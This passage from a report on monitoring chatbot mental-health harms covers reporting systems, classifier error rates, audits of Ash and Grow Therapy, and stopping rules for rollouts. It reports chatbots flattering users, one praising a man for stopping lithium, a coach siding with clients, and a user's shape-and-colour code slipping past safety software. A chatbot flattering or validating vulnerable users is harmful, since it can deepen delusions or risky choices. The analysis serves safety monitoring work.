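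Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians who see a new case of psychosis or mania to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. They suggest recording which systems the patient uses, for how long, whether they use them at night, whether they believe the AI is conscious, and what happens when the patient stops using them. They also want companies to give users and families a way to report harm.

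These are good ideas, but clinicians never see many of the people affected, and young people often tell nobody that they ask chatbots for this kind of help. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, adds that most people have never heard of the existing databases, and that coverage is uneven because governments don't mandate reporting. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* proposes that companies share anonymised cases with researchers and health authorities, including cases in which a user's behaviour looked worrying but no harm followed. Companies could find some of these by monitoring conversations.

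### Recording the version

A box of pills carries a batch number, but a chatbot can change overnight without the user noticing. The Human Line Project's form for relatives collects the platform the person used and when the harm happened, but not the version. The flattering version of GPT-4o was live for less than a week, so an account dated "spring 2025" isn't enough to establish whether the person used it.

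Poor records of who was taking a drug, and when, can distort safety data. One publication from an antidepressant trial of 439 depressed adolescents attributed 12 people with suicidal events to the placebo group. Spielmans and colleagues point out that nine of them were taking an antidepressant when the event happened. Chatbot users who switch between versions would be just as easy to misclassify.

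The company could solve much of this with a reporting button that attaches the chatbot version, the memory settings and any A/B test the user is in. If the user has died or is too ill to report, a relative could supply the account's email address and approximate dates, and the company could look up the rest under strict privacy rules.

### Finding the denominator

Drug regulators can use sales or prescription data to estimate how many people took a medicine. Only the company that runs a chatbot knows how many people used each version, so outsiders have to guess.

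Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore grew by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60 to 33 per cent. A count of incidents alone would not have shown that the rate fell.

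The fall in the rate is less certain than it looks, because it is based on OpenAI's results on difficult test conversations, which the researchers applied to real conversations and to every company's chatbots. If the improvement in the tests didn't carry over, the rate may not have fallen. Their model gave a 59 per cent chance that use had grown while the rate fell, and a 32 per cent chance that the trend was too unclear to classify. OpenAI could reduce the guesswork by publishing monthly user numbers for each version.

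Disproportionality analysis does not require knowing how many people use a product, but it can miss a fault that chatbots share. If half the reports about every chatbot describe delusions, each chatbot has a ratio of 1 when compared with the others, and none stands out. Drug databases contain thousands of dissimilar products to compare with, while the leading chatbots share many faults. The method would work better for comparing two versions of one chatbot, provided that publicity affected reports about both equally.

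### Judging cause

Experts assessing a report of a suspected drug side effect usually ask whether it began after the first dose, eased when the patient stopped the drug, and returned when the patient restarted it, and what else could explain it. Chatbot reports have an advantage over drug reports because a transcript shows exactly what the product did.

The other questions are harder to answer. A man with delusions who stops using a chatbot may also enter hospital, start medication and begin sleeping properly in the same week, so his recovery is weak evidence of whether the chatbot contributed to his delusions. Asking him to use it again to see whether they return would be unethical.

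Experts may also disagree about what happened. In 71 per cent of the Human Line Project's accounts, the clinicians who rated them agreed on whether delusions were present. Allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only 0.44 on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm. They had only brief written accounts, and might agree more if they had full transcripts. Even then, assessors could probably judge a causal link only "possible" or "probable" in most cases. As with antidepressants, measuring how much harm a version causes would take a randomised comparison.

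### Extending Yellow Card

Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting Yellow Card to cover mental health harms from AI. Clinicians would detect and report cases, researchers and developers would work out the cause and fix the model, and regulators would check that the fix had been made.

People can already use Yellow Card to report harm from a mental health app that counts as a medical device, according to NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*. The magazine Pulse reports that the MHRA also encourages family doctors to report suspected errors by the AI tools they use. Yellow Card still leaves out many wellbeing apps and most general-purpose chatbots.

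The MHRA's recent plans don't seem to close this gap. Marshall (2026) reports in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* that the agency's strategy for 2030 includes promises to simplify Yellow Card reporting and use AI to spot problems with medicines earlier. The MHRA's *Patient safety essay competition* (2026) asks medical and pharmacy students how the scheme could better detect harm from AI, but only from AI that is a medical device.

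Adding general-purpose chatbots to the MHRA's reporting form would be relatively easy and would give families one official place to report. But unless companies also had to supply version histories and user numbers, the MHRA would receive the same kind of accounts that the Human Line Project already collects and would be no better able to calculate a rate from them.

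## Detecting harm in live conversations

Reports of harm reach a company late, and most never reach it. The company can instead look for signs of harm in conversations as they happen. Usually, staff define the warning signs, software searches for them, people check what it finds, and the company acts. Even software that is right about 99 per cent of healthy users can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

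### From a definition to an action

The written definition, or taxonomy, has to distinguish between statements that look alike. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, publish the instructions they gave a language model that searched for suicide risk and self-harm in conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's wellness app. "I can't do this anymore" may count if the person means living, but not if they mean a job. Hopelessness alone isn't enough. A clear promise not to act weighs heavily against a flag unless the person is also planning something or getting worse. This rule is debatable, because people who intend to kill themselves sometimes deny it.

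Definitions like these take several attempts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* started with 53 types of message and ended with 28, after three rounds of comparing the researchers' labels with a language model's.

A classifier, the software that applies the definition, usually produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold for a flag. In the same study, the model scored each message from 0 to 10 for each type. The researchers set the threshold at 7 for most types but at 9 for those concerning harm, to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold also misses more real cases. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

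ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, shows the last two steps. An adult user names a contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be notified, and a small trained team reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a brief notification. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*, the notification contains no transcript, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) says the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis. Parents of teenage users can receive similar alerts.

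### Why most flags are wrong when a condition is rare

Suppose 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate, and a classifier has 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity. Among a million users:

- 700 show signs, and the classifier flags 665 of them.
- 999,300 do not, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, or 9,993.

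Only 665 of the 10,658 flagged users, about 6 per cent, are real cases. If specificity rises to 99.9 per cent, false alarms fall to 999 and about 40 per cent of flagged users are real cases. Raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would hardly help, because it would find only 35 more real cases.

On a service with a billion weekly users, the weaker classifier would flag 10.7 million people a week. At five minutes per person, checking them all would take about 22,000 full-time reviewers, compared with about 3,500 for the better classifier.

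A classifier that reads single messages has many chances to wrongly flag each user, so even 99 per cent specificity per user is hard to reach. If healthy users each send 100 messages in a week and the classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 10,000, it will flag about 1 per cent of them that week. With 99.9 per cent specificity per user each week, about 5 per cent of healthy users would get at least one false flag in a year if errors were independent.

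A second check can remove many false alarms. Ash uses one model with a low threshold for flagging messages and a slower one that checks those flags. If a second classifier as good as the 99 per cent one made independent mistakes, about 86 per cent of the people flagged by both would be real cases. In practice, both might make the same mistake, such as flagging a novelist who is writing a suicidal character.

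The right action depends on these numbers. Showing a helpline to 15 people who don't need it may be acceptable if it reaches one who does, but it is not acceptable to wrongly tell 15 families that a relative might be psychotic. Even showing the helpline has a downside, because someone who was only venting may feel misunderstood and say less next time.

### Comparing versions with a weak classifier

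A classifier too weak to guide decisions about individuals can still show that one version of a chatbot is worse than another. If it makes the same errors on both versions, the false alarms largely cancel out in the comparison.

Suppose a new version doubles the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent. The 99 per cent classifier would flag 1.066 per cent of users on the old version and 1.132 per cent on the new one. The algebra, which *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) sets out for a problem in drug discovery, is

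difference in flagged shares = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the multiplier is 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.94, so the classifier shrinks the true difference by only 6 per cent. But false alarms add random noise, so the test needs more people. The table uses the usual sample-size formula, with 95 per cent sensitivity except in the last row.

| Specificity | Flagged users who are real cases | Users per group to detect a doubling | Users per group to detect a 10% rise |
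|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6% | 394,000 | 38 million |
| 99.9% | 40% | 71,000 | 6 million |
| 99.99% | 87% | 39,000 | 2.8 million |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 33,600 | 2.35 million |

A large company could therefore detect a doubling even if 94 per cent of the people its classifier flags are false positives. A 10 per cent rise is much harder to detect. Groups of 5 million would be more than large enough with a perfect classifier, but too small with 99 or even 99.9 per cent specificity.

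Estimating how common a condition is takes more care than comparing two versions, because nothing cancels out. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If 0.1 per cent of content breaks a rule and the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about half of its detections are false. The standard correction is

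true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

With a flagged share of 1.066 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, this gives back the original 0.07 per cent. But if the false alarm rate is really 1.05 per cent, the result is 0.017 per cent, about a quarter as much. OpenAI published no error rates with its own 0.07 per cent estimate, so outsiders can't tell how far off it might be.

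### When the new version changes how people write

The comparison fails if the classifier makes different errors on the two versions. A warmer chatbot might lead healthy people to write more emotionally, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 1.05 per cent. That would raise the flagged share as much as a 76 per cent increase in signs of psychosis, even if nobody became ill.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a new version interrupts people with a warning whenever they mention strange beliefs, and they learn to hint instead. If the detector's sensitivity falls from 95 to 60 per cent while the true rate of harm rises by half, the company would see slightly fewer flags and might conclude that the new version was safer.

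One Ash user set up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to it. Ash's separate safety software missed the later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognised them and offered crisis resources.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when a language model graded other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A correction that assumed equal error rates for both models could favour the wrong model with high confidence.

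The remedy is to have people check a sample from each version. If reviewers read the conversations of 2,000 flagged users of the warmer chatbot, they would find about 120 real cases if only the writing had changed, or about 210 if psychosis had really become 76 per cent more common. When its measured rate jumps, Pinterest similarly relabels the same sample and sends the most influential items to experts before it accepts the change.

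Cases that the classifier missed are much harder to find this way, since they would make up only about 35 users in a million. Pinterest's sampling method would help somewhat. It selects items with high risk scores more often for review, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers read one in ten of the conversations just below the threshold, each case they find there counts as ten. They would probably still miss a conversation in coded language that scored near zero.

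A low count of flags is weak reassurance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in software agents that handle transactions. In one case the judge reported no faults, but the true rate can't be inferred from that result unless people check independently.

### What clinicians disagree about

Checking a classifier requires a set of answers to treat as correct, called a reference standard. For mental health, these answers are usually clinicians' opinions. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

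If each clinician labels a reply correctly with probability a, and their errors are independent, two clinicians agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 71 to 77 per cent then implies that each is right about 82 to 87 per cent of the time, so even a perfect classifier would appear only 82 to 87 per cent accurate when compared with one clinician. Some of the agreement would also happen by chance, since clinicians who called half the replies desirable at random would agree half the time.

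Random disagreement, like a weak classifier, does less damage to comparisons, and for the same reason. The clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, and noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

But the disagreement may not be random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute training session. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

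One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of replies a score of 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of AI, because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, but averaging their scores produces a standard that neither holds, and adding more raters would not resolve the disagreement.

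Narrower questions can produce much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations using a 30-item form about the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance, and an AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. Everyone who wrote the study or rated the conversations worked at Spring Health, which developed the test.

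Clinicians can apply a clear rule consistently, but that doesn't show that the rule identifies the replies that hurt people. A company still has to decide whether a chatbot must keep repeating that it is an AI, and it should publish that decision instead of hiding it in an average.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Most safety tests use invented conversations, but Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real ones, drawn at random from users of the chatbot Ash who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot is trained to offer crisis resources, and separate software scans messages and displays a banner.

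An AI judge read each conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed those that the judge had flagged but the separate software had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings that had to raise a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by Ash's software | 300 | 156 |
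| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but Ash offered no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The team raised the threshold in December because the psychologists couldn't keep up with the false alarms. The higher threshold probably didn't cause the drop from three failures to none, since the judge had flagged each of the September failures at least three times.

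The paper gives a failure rate of 0.38 per cent, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. This makes the rate look low, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. The chatbot failed to offer resources in 3 (nearly 4 per cent) of the 80 confirmed cases that the separate software missed.

The best part of the design is a blind check, in which psychologists reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged. Six contained suicide risk or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The software flagged those six and five others, a specificity of 99.2 per cent. More than half its flags were correct, mainly because as many as 1 per cent of the conversations contained a risk. If it performed equally well at detecting a condition that affects 0.07 per cent of users, only about 1 flag in 13 would be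 correct.

Six cases are too few to show that Ash rarely misses someone at risk. It missed none of the six, but its true failure rate among people at risk could still be as high as 39 per cent. The paper's much lower upper limit of 0.5 per cent is a share of all conversations, most of which involved no risk.

Four of the six people who wrote the paper work for the company that makes Ash, and the company partly funded one of the other two. The transcripts are not public, for good privacy reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the review. The reviewers used the same definition of risk as the rest of the audit, so any risk the definition leaves out would not show up as a disagreement. Even so, the paper includes the judge's instructions and the number of false alarms, so readers can recalculate the results, which few companies make possible.

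### The account of 350,000 coaching conversations

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment but gives less evidence. Grow Therapy, a company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach between therapy sessions. People had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months.

A separate language model checks each message while the coach prepares its reply. For milder concerns, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests support. If a message suggests something more serious, such as active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. The therapist decides whether to restore access.

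Clinicians read only some of the conversations. Scult and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about 30 minutes, so a clinician who reads hundreds of harmless conversations may miss a dangerous one. A separate model scores every conversation, and clinicians focus on safety alerts, low scores and unusually long conversations, while also reading a random sample of the rest.

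This review led to at least two changes. Clinicians noticed that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. The clinicians also found that the coach increasingly took the client's side in arguments with other people, partly because it drew on too much of the earlier conversation. The company shortened the coach's memory, and its scores for sycophancy improved.

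Scult and colleagues do not report the system's sensitivity, its specificity or the number of safety alerts, so their account gives little indication of how many crises it missed. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the scoring model had flagged as in others, but the rates could be 80 and 20 per cent, or 4 and 1 per cent. They also report that clients' language became more positive in 61.9 per cent of conversations, but a coach that flattered people could produce the same result.

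Three of the five people who wrote the account work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. Their system also depends on a therapist who already knows the person and can respond to an alert, which most ChatGPT users don't have.

### Risk that emerges over several conversations

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss a pattern across several. For example, a man might tell a chatbot on Monday that he sees no future, then ask in a new conversation on Thursday how much of a medicine is dangerous. Without a record of Monday's conversation, his question sounds like ordinary caution.

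In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, short factual notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

With GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of safe replies on difficult test cases spread over several conversations rose by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. In long single conversations, OpenAI's wider set of updates raised it by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting levels, so a 50 per cent rise could mean going from 60 to 90 per cent safe replies, or from 20 to 30 per cent.

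The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries could therefore contain serious mistakes, which can affect later conversations. If a summary says a novelist is suicidal when only her character is, ChatGPT may treat her research questions as dangerous until the summary expires.

OpenAI's work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not mania, delusions or emotional reliance, which may develop without any single alarming message. For the 38-year-old woman whose mania developed over four weeks, the useful signs would have been later nights, more messages and growing certainty about her plan. A company could compare each user's habits with their own earlier ones, but this would also flag people who had a new baby or started working nights.

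### The reply, the user's state and the outcome

A company that says it measures harm in conversations could be measuring any of three different things.

| What the company measures | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | Whether the chatbot offered a crisis line | A suitable reply that didn't help |
| The user's state | Whether messages show signs of mania | Someone who hides the signs, or whose state the chatbot didn't affect |
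| The outcome | Whether the user went to hospital | Whether the chatbot was the cause, unless there is a fair comparison |

These measures can give conflicting results. In one of the three Ash failures, the chatbot talked a user out of self-harm without offering crisis resources, but the user later said that the urge had gone and the reply had helped. The chatbot reply that praised the man for stopping his lithium was dangerous, but his own messages may still have looked normal.

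Tests that score a chatbot's replies can also reward it for avoiding a question. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models about the best online resources for someone who had been having suicidal thoughts. Ash answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts and GPT-5 in 93. A test that treated indirect answers as safer would score Ash higher, even though this user was asking for help.

OpenAI's published test scores measure replies, and its weekly percentages measure states.

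### Finding out what happened afterwards

The simplest way to learn about outcomes is to ask users. For *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues surveyed 1,284 new Ash users at the start and again after four weeks. On average, sleep quality rose from 4.4 to 5.0 out of 10, and the number of days users left home rose from 4.8 to 5.1 a week. Agreement with "I have special abilities that others do not", a statement about grandiosity, did not change.

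The study had no comparison group, so some people might have improved without Ash. The survey also included only people still answering at week four, who used Ash more than usual. Two of the four people who wrote the study work for Slingshot AI, and a third received a stipend from it.

The grandiosity result is weak evidence that nobody developed delusions. If 13 people had gone from the lowest answer to the highest, the average would have risen by 0.03 points on a 4-point scale, too little for the study to detect reliably. A company should report both the average and the number of people who got much worse.

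As with a holdback, the company should survey users on both versions, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Consenting users could also name a friend or relative, who might notice a delusion that the user would not report.

Health records could reveal outcomes that nobody reports in a survey. A reasonable arrangement would work like this:

1. The company asks for permission separately from its terms of service, before it assigns anyone to a version.
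2. It sends an independent research centre each consenting user's version, dates and hours of use, but no transcripts.
3. Health services send the centre the dates of relevant diagnoses and hospital admissions for the same people.
4. The centre matches the records, removes the names and publishes only totals.

If 1 in 1,000 users would normally be admitted to a psychiatric hospital within six months, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 23,500 consenting users on each version of the chatbot. If 5 per cent of users consented, the company would have to ask 470,000 people per version. Detecting a 10 per cent rise would take 1.65 million consenting users per version, which is probably unrealistic.

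People who fear surveillance may be the least likely to agree, and some of them will be among those most at risk of psychosis. The comparison between versions would still be fair among those who consented, but its results might not apply to those who refused.

### The privacy cost

False alarms compromise users' privacy as well as wasting reviewers' time. If reviewers read every conversation flagged by the 99 per cent classifier, about 15 of every 16 users whose messages they read would show no signs of psychosis or mania.

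Monitoring can also make harm harder to detect. Most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. If they learn that staff may read their messages or contact their parents, some will stop asking and others will disguise what they mean. A record that someone was suicidal could also leak, or a court could demand it.

Grow Therapy allows only designated quality staff and the client's therapist to access conversations. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from the logs it supplied for the study of delusional spirals before the researchers saw them.

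Much of the information needed for a staged rollout can be collected without identifying anyone. Software can count flags for each version and keep only the totals, and reviewers can check a few thousand conversations with the names removed. This is a modest intrusion, and the comparison could protect millions of people. Alerting a relative requires identifying someone, and a mistaken alert does more damage, so the company should normally ask permission in advance, as Trusted Contact does. Linking accounts to health records also needs consent, but it may intrude less than reading transcripts because the research centre needs to know only which version someone used and whether they later became ill.

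## Stopping rules

A stopping rule states in advance what evidence of harm will lead the company to pause or end a rollout, so that managers can't decide what counts as bad after they have seen the results. The rule has to account for how often the company checks the data, because with enough checks even a safe version will eventually appear, by chance, to cause a statistically significant harm.

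### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Suppose a company gives two groups the same chatbot and compares how often its software flags a crisis in each. If it tests the difference once, at the 5 per cent level, it has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If it tests five times as the data come in, and stops the first time the difference looks significant, the chance rises to 14.2 per cent, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture notes. Ten tests raise it to 19.3 per cent and twenty to 24.8 per cent. Five separate experiments would have a higher chance of at least one false alarm (22.6 per cent) than five tests in one experiment, because each of those tests reuses the earlier data.

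Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that a company that never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually. They were working on a commercial A/B testing service whose customers could watch their results change all day.

A company that ends its test on the first day the new version looks better will also tend to overestimate the improvement, because chance has probably inflated the result that day.

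### Constant and falling thresholds

Statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring a larger difference before stopping. They measure it with a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its typical error. A single test usually requires a z-score of 1.96. For five equally spaced looks, Stuart Pocock's rule requires 2.41 each time, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule sets a very high threshold at the first look and lowers it at each later one. Both rules keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

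| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Suppose 0.07 per cent of users on the old version show signs of psychosis or mania, and the company adds 470,000 people to each group before each look. At the first look, it expects about 330 such people in each group. Pocock's rule would stop the rollout if the new version's group had about 62 more such people than the old version's, a rise of 19 per cent. O'Brien and Fleming's rule would require about 117 more, a rise of 36 per cent.

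Pocock's rule seems the better choice for a chatbot company watching for harm, because an early alarm protects everyone who has not yet received the new version. The rule requires more users, but the company can easily find them. In one example from the University of Washington notes, with four looks at the data, a trial that would otherwise need 165 people per group needs 195 with a Pocock-type rule, which is 18 per cent more, and 168 with an O'Brien-Fleming-type rule. Pocock himself recommends against his own rule, and for judging benefit the notes favour O'Brien and Fleming's approach, because it needs few extra people and its final threshold stays close to 1.96.

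### Checking at any time

Both rules assume that the company fixes the number and spacing of its looks in advance. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed in 1983, is more flexible. The company decides beforehand how much of alpha, the permitted risk of a false alarm, it can use by the time it has collected a given share of the data, and then calculates the threshold for each look. In a trial with 200 expected deaths, an O'Brien-Fleming type of schedule gives a threshold of 4.00 after 58 deaths, 2.81 after 110 and 1.97 at the end.

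The company may choose the dates for looking at the data as it goes along, but the results must not influence the choice. If staff take an extra look because yesterday's numbers seemed worrying, the 5 per cent guarantee no longer holds. The method also assumes that old data stay the same. At a chatbot company, they would change whenever reviewers reclassified last week's flags or hospital records arrived late. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* addresses this problem.

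With an always-valid test, the company can check the data whenever it likes and stop for any reason. Johari and colleagues' version calculates the probability of the data under a range of possible effects, averages these probabilities, and divides the average by the probability of the data if there were no effect. It raises the alarm when this ratio reaches 20. If there is no effect, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the test runs.

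*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that Adobe offers its customers, so companies can already buy this kind of software. Because the method lets a company check results at any time, it requires a stricter threshold. For large samples, the z-score has to reach at least 2.45, and usually more, no matter how late the company checks.

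### The sequential probability ratio test

Z-scores are unreliable when a company expects only a handful of events. The sequential probability ratio test handles small counts better. As data arrive, it compares two possibilities, for example that the rate of an event is unchanged and that it has doubled. Abraham Wald described the test in 1945, and factories used it for quality control during the Second World War.

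Suppose the company knows the usual rate and therefore expects E events so far. If the rate is unchanged, the probability of seeing exactly x events is E^x × e^(−E) / x!. If the rate has doubled, it is (2E)^x × e^(−2E) / x!. Dividing the second by the first gives 2^x × e^(−E), and taking the natural logarithm gives

evidence = 0.693x − E.

Each event that happens adds 0.693 to the evidence for a doubling, and each event that the company expected subtracts 1.

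If the company accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the rate, it raises the alarm when the evidence reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77. It concludes that the rate has not doubled if the evidence falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. Between those values it keeps monitoring. If 5 events were expected by now, 11 events give 2.62 and 12 give 3.32, so the 12th event triggers the alarm.

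| Events expected so far | Events that trigger the alarm | Events that rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Too early |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 or fewer |
| 10 | 19 | 12 or fewer |

If an event normally happens to one user in a million each week and the new version has a million users, the company expects five events in five weeks. If the rate has doubled, the test reaches a decision after five or six expected events on average. A single test at the end, with the same error rates, would need about nine.

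The test can be falsely reassuring about smaller increases. Any rise of less than about 44 per cent lowers the evidence of a doubling on average, because 0.693 × 1.44 is about 1. A version that raised the rate of suicide attempts by 30 per cent would probably pass. The company would have correctly ruled out a doubling, but it should not describe the version as safe.

Vaccine safety researchers have used this approach for two decades. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the records of several healthcare organisations, introduced near-real-time monitoring in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Its researchers developed a variant called MaxSPRT, which uses whichever increase fits the data best instead of assuming a doubling. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used monthly tests of this kind.

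The expected number of events is the part of the method most likely to be wrong. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that when the Datalink team tried the method on older vaccines, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested. Recorded seizure rates had shifted over time, probably because data collection had improved. A chatbot company that upgraded its crisis detector during a rollout could make the same mistake. It should take the expected number from people using the old version in the same weeks, and allow for chance variation in that number if the comparison group is small.

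### How much evidence should stop a release

Medical trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, describes this as usually appropriate. One COVID-19 drug trial, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, planned three interim analyses. The z-score threshold for harm was about 2.37 at each analysis, while the thresholds for benefit were 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36.

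The case for this asymmetry is at least as strong for chatbots. Stopping a test early for benefit means releasing the new version to everyone, so a wrong decision could expose a billion people, whereas stopping early for harm usually leaves people with the version they already have.

A company can set a threshold for stopping by comparing how bad each possible mistake would be. Let F be how bad it would be to stop a safe version, H how bad it would be to continue with a harmful one until the next review, and p the probability that the version is harmful. Stopping is better when p × H > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + H). If continuing with a harmful version would be nine times as bad as stopping a safe one, the company should stop once it thinks the chance of harm is above 10 per cent.

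However, a false stop can also hurt people. If an update would help 1,000 more suicidal users a week reach a crisis line, a false alarm that delays it by two weeks means about 2,000 people miss that help. F is large here, so the company should require firmer evidence before stopping. The FDA makes a similar exception for trials in which a benefit seems to be emerging, because doctors then need a precise estimate of the harm to weigh against it.

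The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of measures. If a company watches ten independent measures and accepts a 5 per cent risk on each, a safe update has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm. A company that releases 50 safe updates a year would stop about 20 of them, and its staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms. It could hold the total risk to 5 per cent by allowing only 0.5 per cent for each measure, but it would then need more users to detect the same harm. It would do better to reserve the strictest monitoring for a few serious outcomes and to respond to an alarm first with a minor step, such as a pause of a few days.

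### Independent monitoring boards

In large medical trials, a data monitoring board judges whether the evidence justifies stopping. It typically consists of three to nine outside experts, including doctors, a statistician and sometimes an ethicist. The board sees the results while the trial is running, but the people conducting the trial do not. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the board's recommendation.

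The FDA recommends that board members have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and advises against choosing people with known strong views about the treatment. A written charter should set out the board's meetings, data and possible recommendations before anyone analyses the results. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that protocols often leave the stopping guidelines vague.

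The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the details of a stopping rule matter. The trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeat in people who had survived a heart attack. Many doctors were so sure the drugs would save lives that they thought it unethical to withhold them. In September 1988 the trial's monitoring board saw 19 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests in one group of about 570 patients and 3 in the other. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it decided that the trial should continue whichever group it was.

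Seven months later the count was 35 against 13. The board then learned that the group with 35 was taking the drugs, and stopped two of the three drugs. If the thresholds it had just approved had been in force in September, the first results would have crossed the one for harm. For the follow-up trial of the third drug, the board accepted a 5 per cent risk of wrongly finding harm and a 2.5 per cent risk of wrongly finding benefit. That trial also ended early, after 15 events in the drug group and 3 in the placebo group.

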